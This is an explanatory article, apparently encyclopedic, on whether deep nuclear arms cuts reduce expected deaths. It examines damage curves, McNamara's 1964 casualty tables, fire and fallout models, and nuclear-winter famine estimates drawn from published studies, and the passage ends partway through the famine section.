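# Nuclear arms reduction and the scale of catastrophe: whether deep cuts in arsenals would lower expected deaths

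## The argument and the terms it uses

Nuclear arms reduction means lowering the number of nuclear weapons that states hold, either by treaty or by a government's own decision. Supporters hope it will make nuclear war less likely and reduce the number of people killed if one still happens.

Deep cuts in nuclear arsenals are less certain to reduce deaths than they may seem. A war fought with 4,000 warheads would probably not kill ten times as many people as one fought with 400. If attackers hit the largest cities first, each later warhead falls on fewer people, and if harvests fail afterwards, famine deaths are limited by the number of people still alive. Some people conclude that a large cut lowers expected deaths only if the remaining arsenal is below some threshold. That conclusion rests on several assumptions, and stating them requires defining some terms.

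### Warheads and arsenals

A warhead is the part of a nuclear weapon that explodes. Its yield is the energy it releases, usually given in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) used 100 kilotons, about eight times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, as a standard in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*. They estimated that such a warhead could destroy about 50 square kilometres by blast and fire. In a typical large city, about 100,000 people live in an area that size.

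The area a warhead destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its yield, so a warhead ten times as powerful destroys only about 4.6 times the area. Ten 100-kiloton warheads, spread out, therefore destroy roughly twice the area that a single one-megaton warhead does, though the total yield is the same. The number of warheads is at best a rough guide to destruction, and a government could offset part of a cut in numbers by fitting larger warheads, which Feiveson and his co-authors warned against.

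The world had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), which the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date.

| State | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
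| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen by more than four-fifths, mostly in the 1990s. It is still falling slowly, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads that they retired earlier. The stockpiles are growing again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they contain about 130 more warheads than the year before. All these figures are estimates, because most nuclear-armed governments publish little. Analysts also lost a source of official data on American and Russian forces when the New START treaty expired in February 2026.

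"The size of an arsenal" can refer to stockpiled, deployed or delivered warheads. The stockpile is all the warheads that the armed forces hold for use. Deployed warheads are those already on missiles or at bases with operational bombers and other aircraft. The United States has about 1,770 of these and Russia about 1,796, out of about 4,012 worldwide, and more than half of the world total are on high alert. Delivered warheads are those that reach their targets and explode. The death toll depends on how many are delivered, but treaties limit stockpiles or deployments. No table lists the number delivered, because it depends on the war. An enemy may destroy some warheads on the ground, some missiles will fail, and a government may hold others back.

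### What the warheads are for

Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly for deterrence, which means dissuading an enemy from attacking by threatening retaliation it would find unacceptable. The threat works only if enough warheads would survive a surprise attack, or first strike. The surviving warheads make up the second-strike force. Feiveson and colleagues calculated that about half of a 2,000-warhead arsenal would survive, a result that depended mostly on how many bombers were on alert and how many submarines were at sea. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. Jervis explained in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that without it, even a state that prefers peace may attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise.

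Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's nuclear and other military forces, which takes many warheads. *Nuclear Strategy and Targeting Doctrine* (1999), a chapter from a book advocating deep cuts, gives a figure of perhaps 3,000 targets for Russia's nuclear forces and the sites that support and command them. Countervalue means aiming at cities and industry, which takes far fewer warheads. The chapter estimates that 100 delivered American warheads would destroy the society and economy of Russia or China.

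That low number is the basis of minimum deterrence, the policy of keeping only as many warheads as a state needs to threaten unacceptable retaliation. Its advocates called for deep cuts, which would remove most of a state's warheads, for example by going from several thousand to a few hundred. According to SIPRI (2022), one of their reasons was to make the catastrophe less severe if deterrence between Russia and the United States failed. The threshold argument casts doubt on this reason.

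### Expected deaths

In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two founders of arms control theory, gave it the aims of avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence of a war if one occurs. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, calls these aims canonical. Leaving aside the arms competition, they correspond to the two factors in a simple formula:

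Expected deaths = (probability of war) × (average deaths if war comes)

The probability has to refer to some period, say a year. The average is there because a war could be of almost any size, from a single warhead to thousands. Write q(n) for the chance that a war, once begun, involves n delivered warheads, and D(n) for the number of people who die when n warheads explode. Then:

Average deaths if war comes = the sum, over every n, of q(n) × D(n)

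Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, and a war would be equally likely to kill 10 million people or 300 million. The average death toll of a war is then 155 million, and expected deaths are 1.55 million a year. The actual number would be zero in nearly every year, but the expected figure is still useful for comparing policies because it reflects both the likelihood and the severity of war.

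D(n), drawn as a graph, is the damage curve, and most of the dispute is about its shape.

### The five premises

Put in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Above some number of delivered warheads, further ones add few deaths.
2. A war would exceed that number both before and after the cut.
3. The targets stay the same.
4. The probability of war stays the same.
5. What matters is the number of deaths.

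So a cut lowers expected deaths only if it takes the war below that number.

Each premise concerns one part of the formula. The first describes the shape of D(n), and the third is that this curve doesn't shift when planners have fewer warheads to assign. The second is a claim about q(n), how large wars would be. The fourth is that the probability of war stays constant, and the fifth is that only deaths count, not other outcomes such as the collapse of civilization.

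No single author seems to have stated the whole argument. *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a Cold War essay in Time, states the first premise almost explicitly when it says that past an upper limit, additions to destructiveness become "more and more marginal." The strategist Bernard Brodie came closest to stating the whole argument in 1976. According to Krepon's summary, Brodie thought that only very low numbers of weapons could limit the destructiveness of a war, and that arms control could do little about the probability of war, which was extremely low anyway. According to Jervis's summary, Brodie said that the destruction could not be limited at all. In both summaries, Brodie concluded that the best reason for arms control was to save money.

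Schelling was just as sceptical in 1985, though on different grounds. "Nobody ever offers a convincing reason for preferring smaller numbers," he wrote, as quoted by Krepon in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013). Schelling accepted saving money as a legitimate reason, but he complained that negotiators had become absorbed in counting weapons and had stopped asking which kinds tempt a government to strike first. His argument is a reason to care less about numbers, but it isn't evidence of where a damage curve flattens.

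Feiveson and colleagues accepted something like the first premise but drew the opposite conclusion. They proposed cutting each superpower's arsenal to a tenth, and granted that the remaining weapons could do many times more than an "unthinkable" level of damage. They still expected an all-out war to be less destructive after the cut, especially for countries not involved, which would receive less radioactive fallout and less smoke. Damage could therefore be saturated in the superpowers but not in other countries.

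The Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues* makes a similar judgement about cuts that had already happened. The number of weapons in the American stockpile fell by 30 percent between 1967 and 1983, and its total yield fell by 75 percent between 1960 and 1983, largely because more accurate missiles had less need for very large warheads. The essay credits the decline with lessening some of the dangers of nuclear war, even though the arsenal was still far above any proposed threshold.

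### Three damage curves

An invented example shows how much depends on the curve. A state cuts its arsenal from 4,000 warheads, roughly the current stockpile of Russia or the United States, to 1,000 and then to 200, close to Britain's. For simplicity, every warhead it owns explodes in a war, and 4,000 warheads kill 400 million people.

On a proportional curve, each warhead kills 100,000 people, no matter how many came before it. On a flattening curve, each additional 500 warheads kill about 63 percent of those still alive among the 400 million, so the number of deaths from n warheads is D(n) = 400 million × (1 − e^(−n/500)). On a step curve, any war with fewer than 500 warheads kills 20 million people, and any war with 500 or more kills 400 million.

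| Warheads exploded | Deaths, proportional (millions) | Deaths, flattening (millions) | Deaths, step at 500 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 346 | 400 |
| 200 | 20 | 132 | 20 |

With a 1 percent chance of war each year, expected deaths per year are one-hundredth of each figure.

The proportional curve has no threshold, and the cut to 1,000 spares 300 million people if war comes. On the step curve, the same cut spares nobody and the next one, from 1,000 to 200, spares 380 million, so the words "only if" are strictly true for that curve.

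They are false on the flattening curve. The cut to 1,000 spares 54 million people, more than the Soviet and Chinese dead of the Second World War together (about 40 million, on the figures in *Nuclear Strategy and Targeting Doctrine*). The later cut does spare far more people per warhead, about 268,000 for each of the next 800 removed, compared with about 18,000 for each of the first 3,000. It is therefore reasonable to say that a cut helps much more once it goes below the bend. But the claim that a cut helps only if it goes below the bend requires a curve that is exactly level above some number, and only the step is, of the three curves. To imply such a curve, the first premise would have to say "no deaths" instead of "few deaths".

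Even if deaths jump at a single arsenal size, a cut can lower expected deaths without being certain to go below that size. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the jump is at 2,000 warheads and an 80% chance that it is at 500. A cut from 4,000 to 1,000 then has a 20% chance of sparing 380 million people, or 76 million on average.

The argument's other premises also matter, including the probability of war. On the flattening curve, the cut to 1,000 lowers deaths by about 13.5 percent, so a rise in the yearly chance of war from 1 percent to 1.16 percent would cancel the whole gain. On the proportional curve, the chance would have to quadruple. Cuts could plausibly raise the chance of war. The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible* suggests that if the United States destroyed all its weapons overnight, a war might be less destructive but the risk of global war would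 probably rise.

The reduction in deaths also depends on the size of the war. If only a tenth of the arsenal exploded, the cut from 4,000 warheads to 1,000 would reduce the number exploded from 400 to 100. On the flattening curve, deaths would fall from about 220 million to 73 million. That reduction of about 147 million is much larger than the 54 million in the all-out war, because the curve is steeper when fewer warheads explode.

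### Two different thresholds

"Threshold" has two meanings in this debate, and people often run them together.

The saturation point is the number of warheads beyond which further ones add few deaths, because attackers have run out of large cities. Analysts working for Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary in the 1960s, called it the "knee" of the curve. The curve of deaths against warheads flattens gradually there.

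The climate threshold is a supposed number of warheads below which a war would not cause a global famine. It comes from the theory of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere and causes years of cooling and failed harvests. If the threshold exists, deaths jump when a war crosses it, much as on the step curve. Carl Sagan and others proposed figures for it. Carnegie Endowment (2020) treats the matter as unsettled and calls for new studies of which changes in the numbers, yields and targets of weapons would make nuclear winter much less likely. If yields and targets also matter, a single number of warheads may not describe the threshold.

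The saturation point and the climate threshold need not fall at the same arsenal size. Even if an arsenal is well past the saturation point for deaths from blast and fire in the countries at war, a cut could bring it below the climate threshold and save an enormous number of people elsewhere. *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit* (2018) proposes a different kind of limit, 100 warheads per country, on the ground that an attacker who used more would do unacceptable damage to its own society even if nobody retaliated. This limit is based on the attacker's self-interest, so it leaves open how many more foreigners would die if the attacker exceeded it.

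Some people who study the worst wars think each additional warhead does more harm as a war grows. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, holds that the costs of nuclear war rise "super-linearly" with its size, because the largest wars could wreck modern civilization and perhaps the climate. *Additional nuclear risk research ideas*, a set of working notes, attributes a related assumption to people who give great weight to the distant future, known as longtermists. They assume that preventing a war of several thousand warheads matters far more than preventing a small one. The notes question this because a small war might make later conflicts more likely. These views are compatible with a flattening death count if the extra cost comes from the collapse of civilization, which the fifth premise leaves out. But if deaths themselves rise super-linearly, the first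 premise is wrong, and the warheads most worth removing are the first few thousand from the largest arsenals.

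## Deaths from blast, fire and fallout as the number of warheads rises

The argument's first premise, that above some number further warheads add few deaths, goes back to calculations that American defense officials made in the 1960s. They counted direct deaths, which are deaths from blast, fire or radioactive fallout soon after an attack. Direct deaths rise more slowly than the number of warheads, but on the officials' figures they keep rising well past the point where McNamara judged that they levelled off.

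### Why later warheads kill fewer people

The main reason is that cities differ greatly in size. In many countries they roughly follow Zipf's law: the second-largest city has about half as many people as the largest, the third-largest about a third as many, and so on. The city of rank r then has C/r inhabitants, where C is the population of the largest. Suppose an attacker puts one warhead on each city, starting with the largest, and each warhead kills the same fraction f of the inhabitants. The first n warheads kill:

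D(n) = f × C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ f × C × (ln n + 0.58)

Doubling the number of warheads, n, adds f × C × ln 2 deaths, or about 0.69 × f × C, whatever the starting number. Going from 100 warheads to 200 therefore adds as many deaths as going from 800 to 1,600, which takes eight times as many extra warheads.

A curve of this kind bends along its whole length, so it has no real knee. The point where it seems to bend most depends on the range of the graph. A bend that appears at 400 warheads on a graph ending at 1,600 will appear at 4,000 on a graph ending at 16,000.

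Soviet cities fitted the rule fairly well, except for the largest ones. The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, a draft memorandum that McNamara wrote for President Johnson in December 1964, projected that by 1970 the 50 largest Soviet cities would hold 44.7 million people, the 100 largest 58.7 million and the 200 largest 73.4 million. Going from 50 cities to 100 added 14.0 million people, and going from 100 to 200 added 14.7 million. Going from 10 to 20 added only 8.5 million, because the biggest Soviet cities were smaller than Zipf's law would predict from the rest.

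A big city also covers more ground than one warhead can destroy. An attacker can send several, but their blast areas overlap, so each additional warhead kills fewer people than the one before. If each warhead alone would kill a fraction p of a city's people, and their effects are independent, n warheads kill a fraction 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 30 percent, two warheads kill 51 percent of the city, three kill 66 percent and four kill 76 percent. In 1979 a Pentagon contractor, Science Applications, used a variation on this formula, corrected for overlap and uneven population density, to estimate deaths among 144 million people in 1,532 Soviet population centres. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organization, describes the method. Earlier planners had worried less about wasting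 warheads. The first integrated American war plan, from the end of the Eisenhower administration, aimed ten bombs each at some cities.

More powerful warheads bring diminishing returns too, because the area exposed to a given blast pressure grows only as the two-thirds power of the yield. This two-thirds rule holds because the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows as the cube root of the yield, and area grows as the square of distance. Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, apply the rule to Hiroshima, where a 15-kiloton bomb burned out an area about 2 kilometres in radius. A one-megaton weapon releases 67 times as much energy. The cube root of 67 is about 4, so the radius should be about 8 kilometres and the area about 16 times as large.

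Analysts allow for this by measuring attacks in equivalent megatons. They raise the yield of each warhead, in megatons, to the two-thirds power and multiply the result by the number of warheads. A one-megaton warhead counts as 1, a 475-kiloton warhead as 0.61, a 100-kiloton warhead as 0.22 and a ten-megaton warhead as 4.6.

### McNamara's table

McNamara's memorandum estimates the damage one-megaton warheads would do to the Soviet Union if the attacker aimed them at cities to kill as many people as possible. It assumes a population of 240 million, of whom 140 million live in cities, and very little shelter from fallout. The last column below gives the additional deaths per additional warhead, relative to the row above.

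| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Deaths per added warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 250,000 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 37,500 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 22,500 |

Each of the last 400 warheads kills less than a tenth as many people as each of the first 100. McNamara saw "rapidly diminishing returns" beyond about 400 warheads, the saturation point, or "knee", that people still cite. He pointed out that beyond about 850, the attacker would be hitting towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

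The knee is clear in the column for industry, where the first 100 warheads destroy half and going from 400 to 1,600 adds only six percentage points. It is much harder to see in the deaths. Successive doublings from 100 to 1,600 warheads add 21, 22, 26 and 24 million deaths, with the largest increase between 400 and 800, just after the supposed knee. McNamara correctly described that increase as "only about ten percentage points" of the population, but ten percent of the Soviet population was 24 million people.

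The deaths are close to what Zipf's law predicts. The formula D(n) = 25 + 23 × log₂(n/100), where D(n) is deaths in millions and n is the number of warheads, matches every entry in the table to within 3 million, and it never levels off.

The first premise is therefore right about deaths per warhead but wrong, over this range, about total deaths. Cutting the number of warheads delivered from 1,600 to 800 lowers the toll by a fifth, cutting it to 400 lowers it by 42 percent, and cutting it to 200 lowers it by 61 percent. These reductions are far from proportional, but the chance of war would have to rise by a quarter to cancel the benefit of going from 1,600 to 800, and by about three-quarters to cancel the benefit of going to 400.

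The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the attacker runs out of towns. At 1,600 warheads, 97 million of the 140 million city dwellers would already be dead. McNamara also estimated that the missiles left after a Soviet first strike could kill 105 million people if all were aimed at cities, and that adding about 600 bomber weapons would kill only 10 to 15 million more. A cut from 10,000 delivered warheads to 5,000 might therefore spare very few people in the country under attack. The table doesn't support the same conclusion for a cut from 1,600 to 800.

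The figure of 400 also refers to one-megaton warheads, and many modern warheads are much smaller, so it must be converted before it is applied to a modern arsenal. About 1,860 warheads of 100 kilotons would make up 400 equivalent megatons. That probably overstates the number required, since one megaton is far more than is needed to destroy a small town and an attacker can distribute smaller warheads more efficiently. Even so, 400 modern warheads may well be too few to reach McNamara's knee.

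Fallout, the radioactive dust that comes down after a nuclear explosion, adds deaths but doesn't much change how they rise with the number of warheads. At 1,600 warheads, 21 million of the deaths are outside the cities. When McNamara recalculated, assuming the Soviet Union had built fallout shelters for everybody, that figure fell to 3 million and total deaths fell to 95 million. Each doubling of the number of warheads still added between 15 and 23 million deaths. Within cities, fallout adds few deaths to those from blast. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that people with enough protection to survive the blast are usually protected from fallout too, and the others die before fallout can harm them.

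For a Soviet attack on the United States, the memorandum assumes ten-megaton warheads and a population of 210 million with little shelter. One hundred warheads kill 88 million people, 200 kill 116 million, 400 kill 143 million and 800 kill 164 million. The doublings add 28, 27 and 21 million, so deaths begin to level off only after two-thirds of the population is dead. The share of industry destroyed rises from 39 percent to 50, 61 and 71 percent, about ten points with each doubling, and does not level off as it does in the Soviet case.

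### What the officials wanted the figures for

In their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, described how McNamara's staff decided how large a nuclear force to buy. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, officials judged that American forces would be large enough if, after a Soviet first strike, they could still kill between a fifth and a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of the country's industry. They called this capability "assured destruction". Enthoven and Smith thought that adding warheads would increase the destruction, but with sharply diminishing returns for the money spent.

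The 1964 memorandum set a slightly higher standard, destroying about 25 percent of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. In its table, 400 warheads meet that standard. McNamara argued that once American forces could do that much, the only good reason to buy more was to limit damage to the United States. He used this reasoning to argue against a new bomber that the Air Force wanted.

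The knee is therefore the point at which another warhead no longer added enough deterrence to justify its cost. Someone deciding whether to buy the 800th warhead could reasonably ignore the 65,000 people it would kill, because the threat was already terrible enough, but that is no reason to ignore them when deciding whether to dismantle it. The threshold argument applies a number meant for decisions about buying warheads to decisions about dismantling them.

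The curve didn't determine how many missiles the United States bought. Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, who wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large. The Air Force had asked for between 2,400 and 10,000.

Two other sources give higher estimates than the 1964 table. For 100 one-megaton-equivalent warheads, Enthoven and Smith estimate 37 million deaths (15 percent of the population) and the loss of 59 percent of industry. For 200, they estimate losses of 21 percent of the population and 72 percent of industry. In their estimates, the second hundred warheads add about 15 million deaths, compared with 21 million in the 1964 table, so their curve flattens sooner. In a 1967 speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara said that 400 delivered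 weapons would kill over a third of the Soviet population, while the 1964 table put the figure at 28 percent.

The Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965) gives some of the reasons. Newer data had raised the estimated deaths from small attacks, and officials had changed how they measured industry. The 1964 index combined general industrial output with war industries, which were concentrated in a few places, so a few warheads seemed to destroy a great deal. Part of the knee in the industrial column therefore came from the index. The new measure lowered the estimated industrial damage at every level of attack, yet Enthoven and Smith's figures are higher than those of 1964, so officials presumably revised the estimates again.

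### Fire and the recalculation of 2001

All these estimates depend on a model of how people die in a nuclear explosion. The standard model bases the chance of death on the peak pressure of the blast, using death rates at each pressure from Hiroshima. Daugherty and colleagues believed that nearly all government calculations worked this way. The physicist Theodore Postol objected that a weapon much larger than the Hiroshima bomb would start fires over so wide an area that they would merge into one. He argued that the heat and gases would then kill people who had survived the blast before they could walk out.

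Daugherty and his co-authors built a second model to address this objection. It assumes that everyone in the burning area dies, except in the outermost 2 kilometres, where half do, and that the Hiroshima rates apply beyond the fire. Because the radius of the fire was the main unknown, they tried 8, 12 and 15 kilometres for a one-megaton explosion. They simulated 100 such explosions over the centres of the 100 largest American urban areas. The blast model gave 14 million deaths, and the fire model gave 23, 42 or 56 million, depending on the radius.

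Estimated deaths from a 100-warhead attack therefore vary fourfold, from 14 million in the blast model to 56 million if mass fires are included. For an attack with thousands of megatons, the same study found that the choice of model hardly matters, because almost everybody in the cities dies in either case. Mass fires would therefore increase deaths from small attacks much more than deaths from the largest ones. This supports the threshold argument, because if 100 warheads kill 56 million people instead of 14 million, a cut from thousands of warheads to 100 spares 42 million fewer people than the blast model implies. Nobody can confidently predict how far such fires would spread, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only cities that nuclear weapons have hit, and those bombs were far smaller.

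McKinzie and colleagues applied several models to Russia. They used a grid of the world's population in 1999, added up the people living within 4 kilometres of each cell, and aimed warheads at the cells with the highest totals, keeping the aimpoints at least 8 kilometres apart. One scenario uses all 192 warheads from a single Trident submarine, which carries 24 missiles with eight 475-kiloton warheads each. The other uses 150 Minuteman missiles from one base in North Dakota, each with a 300-kiloton warhead. The table shows deaths in millions if all the warheads explode in the air.

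| Model | 192 warheads of 475 kilotons | 150 warheads of 300 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Blast, with everyone in reinforced-concrete buildings | 17.6 | 9.4 |
| Standard blast model | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| Mass fire | 54.3 | 56.2 |

McKinzie and colleagues regard the concrete-building model as highly conservative. Of the other two models, one gives an estimate for the Minuteman attack nearly 80 percent higher than the other. If the warheads exploded on the ground instead, fallout would reduce the differences between the models, and the dead and injured would total nearly 60 million.

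The submarine's warheads amount to 117 equivalent megatons and the Minuteman warheads to 67, yet the death tolls in the last two rows are close, and in the mass-fire model the Minuteman attack kills more people. This is because each Minuteman missile could be aimed at a separate city anywhere in the country, whereas McKinzie and colleagues limited the submarine to targets in European Russia. They also assumed that the eight warheads on a Trident missile had to land within 200 kilometres of one another, so a large but isolated city such as Murmansk would have used up all eight.

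In the standard blast model, each Minuteman warhead kills about 210,000 people, roughly as many as each of the early warheads in McNamara's table, although its yield is less than a third as large. The two less conservative models imply that a government that cut its arsenal to 150 well-placed warheads could still kill between a fifth and more than a third of all Russians. Both figures may be slightly too high in absolute terms, because the 1999 grid probably overstated Russia's population by about ten percent.

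### Each country has its own curve

In the same study, McKinzie and colleagues estimated how many 475-kiloton warheads would threaten a quarter of each country's population, McNamara's standard. They drew non-overlapping circles around the most densely populated places and counted everyone inside. Each circle had a radius of 9 kilometres, to match the area in which Postol's model predicts a mass fire.

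| Population under attack | A quarter of the population (millions) | Warheads needed | People per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 38.0 | 51 | 744,000 |
| United States | 64.7 | 124 | 522,000 |
| China | 320.3 | 368 | 870,000 |
| France | 14.4 | 25 | 578,000 |
| United Kingdom | 14.1 | 19 | 742,000 |
| North Korea | 5.5 | 4 | 1,377,000 |
| All 19 NATO members in 1999 | 188.7 | 300 | 629,000 |

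These counts are probably too low because the population figures are more than 25 years old. China in particular has urbanized a great deal since 1999, so each warhead would now reach more people there. However, the outer 2 kilometres make up about two-fifths of the area of a circle with a 9-kilometre radius, and if half the people in that ring survived, as Daugherty and colleagues assumed, each warhead would kill roughly a fifth fewer.

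The differences between countries matter more than the exact numbers. On these figures, 368 warheads far exceed McNamara's standard in an attack on Russia but only just meet it in an attack on China. Threatening a quarter of the people in Russia, China and NATO together would take 719 warheads and put about 547 million people at risk. A war among several large countries exposes many more big cities, so deaths keep rising steeply up to a higher number of warheads. A cut that would save few lives in a war between two countries could therefore save many in a wider one.

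### What the curve leaves out

*The Effects of Nuclear War* reports that government studies from the 1970s of attacks on nuclear forces counted only deaths in the first 30 days, excluding later deaths from lower doses of radiation and from economic disruption. According to the report's appendix on such calculations, analysts had not yet properly formulated the question of whether a country could recover, and most of the factors they left out would make the result worse. Daugherty and colleagues thought that exposure, starvation and disease could kill as many people as the direct effects, or more.

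Nobody seems to have plotted these indirect deaths against the number of warheads, but including them would probably flatten the curve. Hospitals, power stations, refineries and ports are mostly in or near large cities, and the first 100 warheads in McNamara's table destroy half of Soviet industry. Many of the people killed by the 800th warhead might have died anyway, of untreated injuries or hunger, after the first few hundred. Indirect deaths therefore support the first premise better than McNamara's own figures do, at least within the countries at war. Famine elsewhere depends on soot and may not follow the same curve.

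Evacuation could reduce deaths as much as a large cut in warheads. *The Effects of Nuclear War* gives estimates that an American attack on Soviet military, economic and population targets would kill 40 to 50 percent of the population if people stayed where they were, and 22 to 26 percent if they had evacuated the cities. That difference is larger than the effect of halving the number of warheads from 1,600 to 800. Evacuation also makes deaths rise more evenly with the number of warheads, because the attacker no longer has a few crowded places to hit first. The Science Applications study considered how to find and target the evacuees.

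The bend in the curve also depends on the order of attack. McNamara's table assumes an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible and starts with the targets where the most people would die. If the attacker hit the same cities in random order, with one warhead each, expected deaths would rise in proportion to the number of warheads, so halving the warheads would halve the expected deaths. A real war plan would fall between these cases.

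The horizontal axis shows delivered warheads, and a government needs many more than that in its arsenal. The Department of Defense estimated the fraction of the force that would be delivered by multiplying four rates: the share of weapons on alert, the share of those that would survive an enemy attack, the share of survivors that would work, and the share of working weapons that would get through the enemy's defences. At the rates McNamara's analysts expected, it would take 540 Minuteman missiles to bring 150 Soviet cities under attack. It would take 950 if the Soviet Union defended 15 cities against missiles and used 300 of its own missiles against the Minuteman force.

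Stockpiles of very different sizes can therefore cause the same number of deaths, and retiring 100 warheads can change the number delivered by more or less than 100. If a government retires missiles that an enemy would have destroyed on the ground, it may be able to deliver almost as many warheads in retaliation, and kill almost as many people, as before.

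## Deaths from cooling and famine as the number of warheads rises

Blast, fire and fallout kill people mainly in the countries under attack. In the highest estimates, a nuclear war kills billions of people, mostly through hunger in other countries during a nuclear winter. Famine deaths may rise faster than the number of warheads in smaller wars, but in very large wars they rise more slowly, as direct deaths do. Scientists disagree about whether enough soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a famine.

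### From burning cities to failed harvests

In 2021 Congress ordered a review of the evidence by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), divides the problem into a chain of steps, from fires to hunger, and the number of warheads matters differently at each one.

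The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas lines and damaging equipment. If the fires merge in fairly still air, they can form a firestorm, in which a rising column of hot air pulls in wind from every side and nearly everything combustible burns. Otherwise the wind may drive a front of flame, called a conflagration. Evidence from the Second World War suggests that a firestorm needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, half the buildings alight at once, winds below 3.6 metres per second and a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres. Hiroshima had about 39 kilograms of fuel per square metre, compared with about 156 in Hamburg, where bombing caused a firestorm in 1943.

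Many modern cities may have too little fuel for a mass fire. The National Academies give average fuel loads for American cities, counting the open ground between buildings, of 13 kilograms per square metre in residential districts, 24 in commercial ones and 44 in industrial ones. Most climate studies still assume that every warhead starts a mass fire, which the Academies consider unlikely.

The soot from a fire is the product of four numbers:

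Soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × fraction of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned

The Hiroshima firestorm covered 11.65 square kilometres. If all its fuel burned, and each kilogram gave off 20 grams of soot, the fire produced about 9,000 tonnes of soot, or 0.009 teragrams (Tg). Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Colorado, and colleagues used the 20-gram figure in 2019. A hundred such fires would produce 0.9 Tg. The usual estimate for a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs on Indian and Pakistani cities is higher, at 5 Tg, because Toon's group assumed that fuel rises with population, at about 11 tonnes per person, and those cities are very crowded.

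If fuel does follow population, soot rises less than proportionally with the number of warheads, for the same reason that direct deaths do. Attackers who begin with the most crowded places burn the most fuel with their first warheads, and a second warhead on a burning city has less fuel left to ignite.

The soot must then reach the stratosphere to cool the climate for years. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow remove most of it within about a week. The stratosphere, which begins between about 7 and 20 kilometres up depending on latitude, has almost no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Dark particles also absorb sunlight and warm the air around them, which lifts them further. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres in this way. The height of a plume depends on how intensely each fire burns, so a thousand weak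 fires could cool the climate less than a hundred firestorms.

Soot in the stratosphere blocks sunlight, again with diminishing returns, because a particle can't absorb light that other particles have already absorbed. The National Academies compiled results from published models and found a nearly straight line up to about 5 Tg. For larger amounts they fitted a curve, which simplifies to:

Change in sunlight = 124.3 × e^(−0.0276m) − 123.1

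Here m is the soot in the stratosphere in the second year after the war, in Tg. The change is in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which normally receives about 184 from sunlight. The first 25 Tg of soot removes about 61 watts, and each further 25 Tg removes about half as much as the last: 31 watts, then 16, then 8.

Cooling partly offsets these diminishing returns. Land cools within weeks of losing sunlight, and colder land keeps its snow for longer, which reflects more sunlight and cools it further. Crops can also fail outright where the growing season becomes too cold or too short. Famine deaths therefore need not level off smoothly as the number of warheads rises.

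### From lost harvests to deaths

The most widely quoted famine figures come from a 2022 paper in Nature Food by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues. They used simulations of six wars that put between 5 and 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. They fed the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight from a climate model into a crop model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and used a third model to estimate the catch of wild sea fish. They assumed that other crops would decline by the average of these four.

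With 5 Tg of soot, the world's cropland cools by up to 1.5°C and the calories from crops fall by 7 percent over the first five years. That fall in calories would exceed the largest drop since records began in 1961. With 47 Tg, the loss reaches about 50 percent. With 150 Tg, cropland cools by up to 14.8°C and the loss is about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Fishing does little to replace the lost calories, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories.

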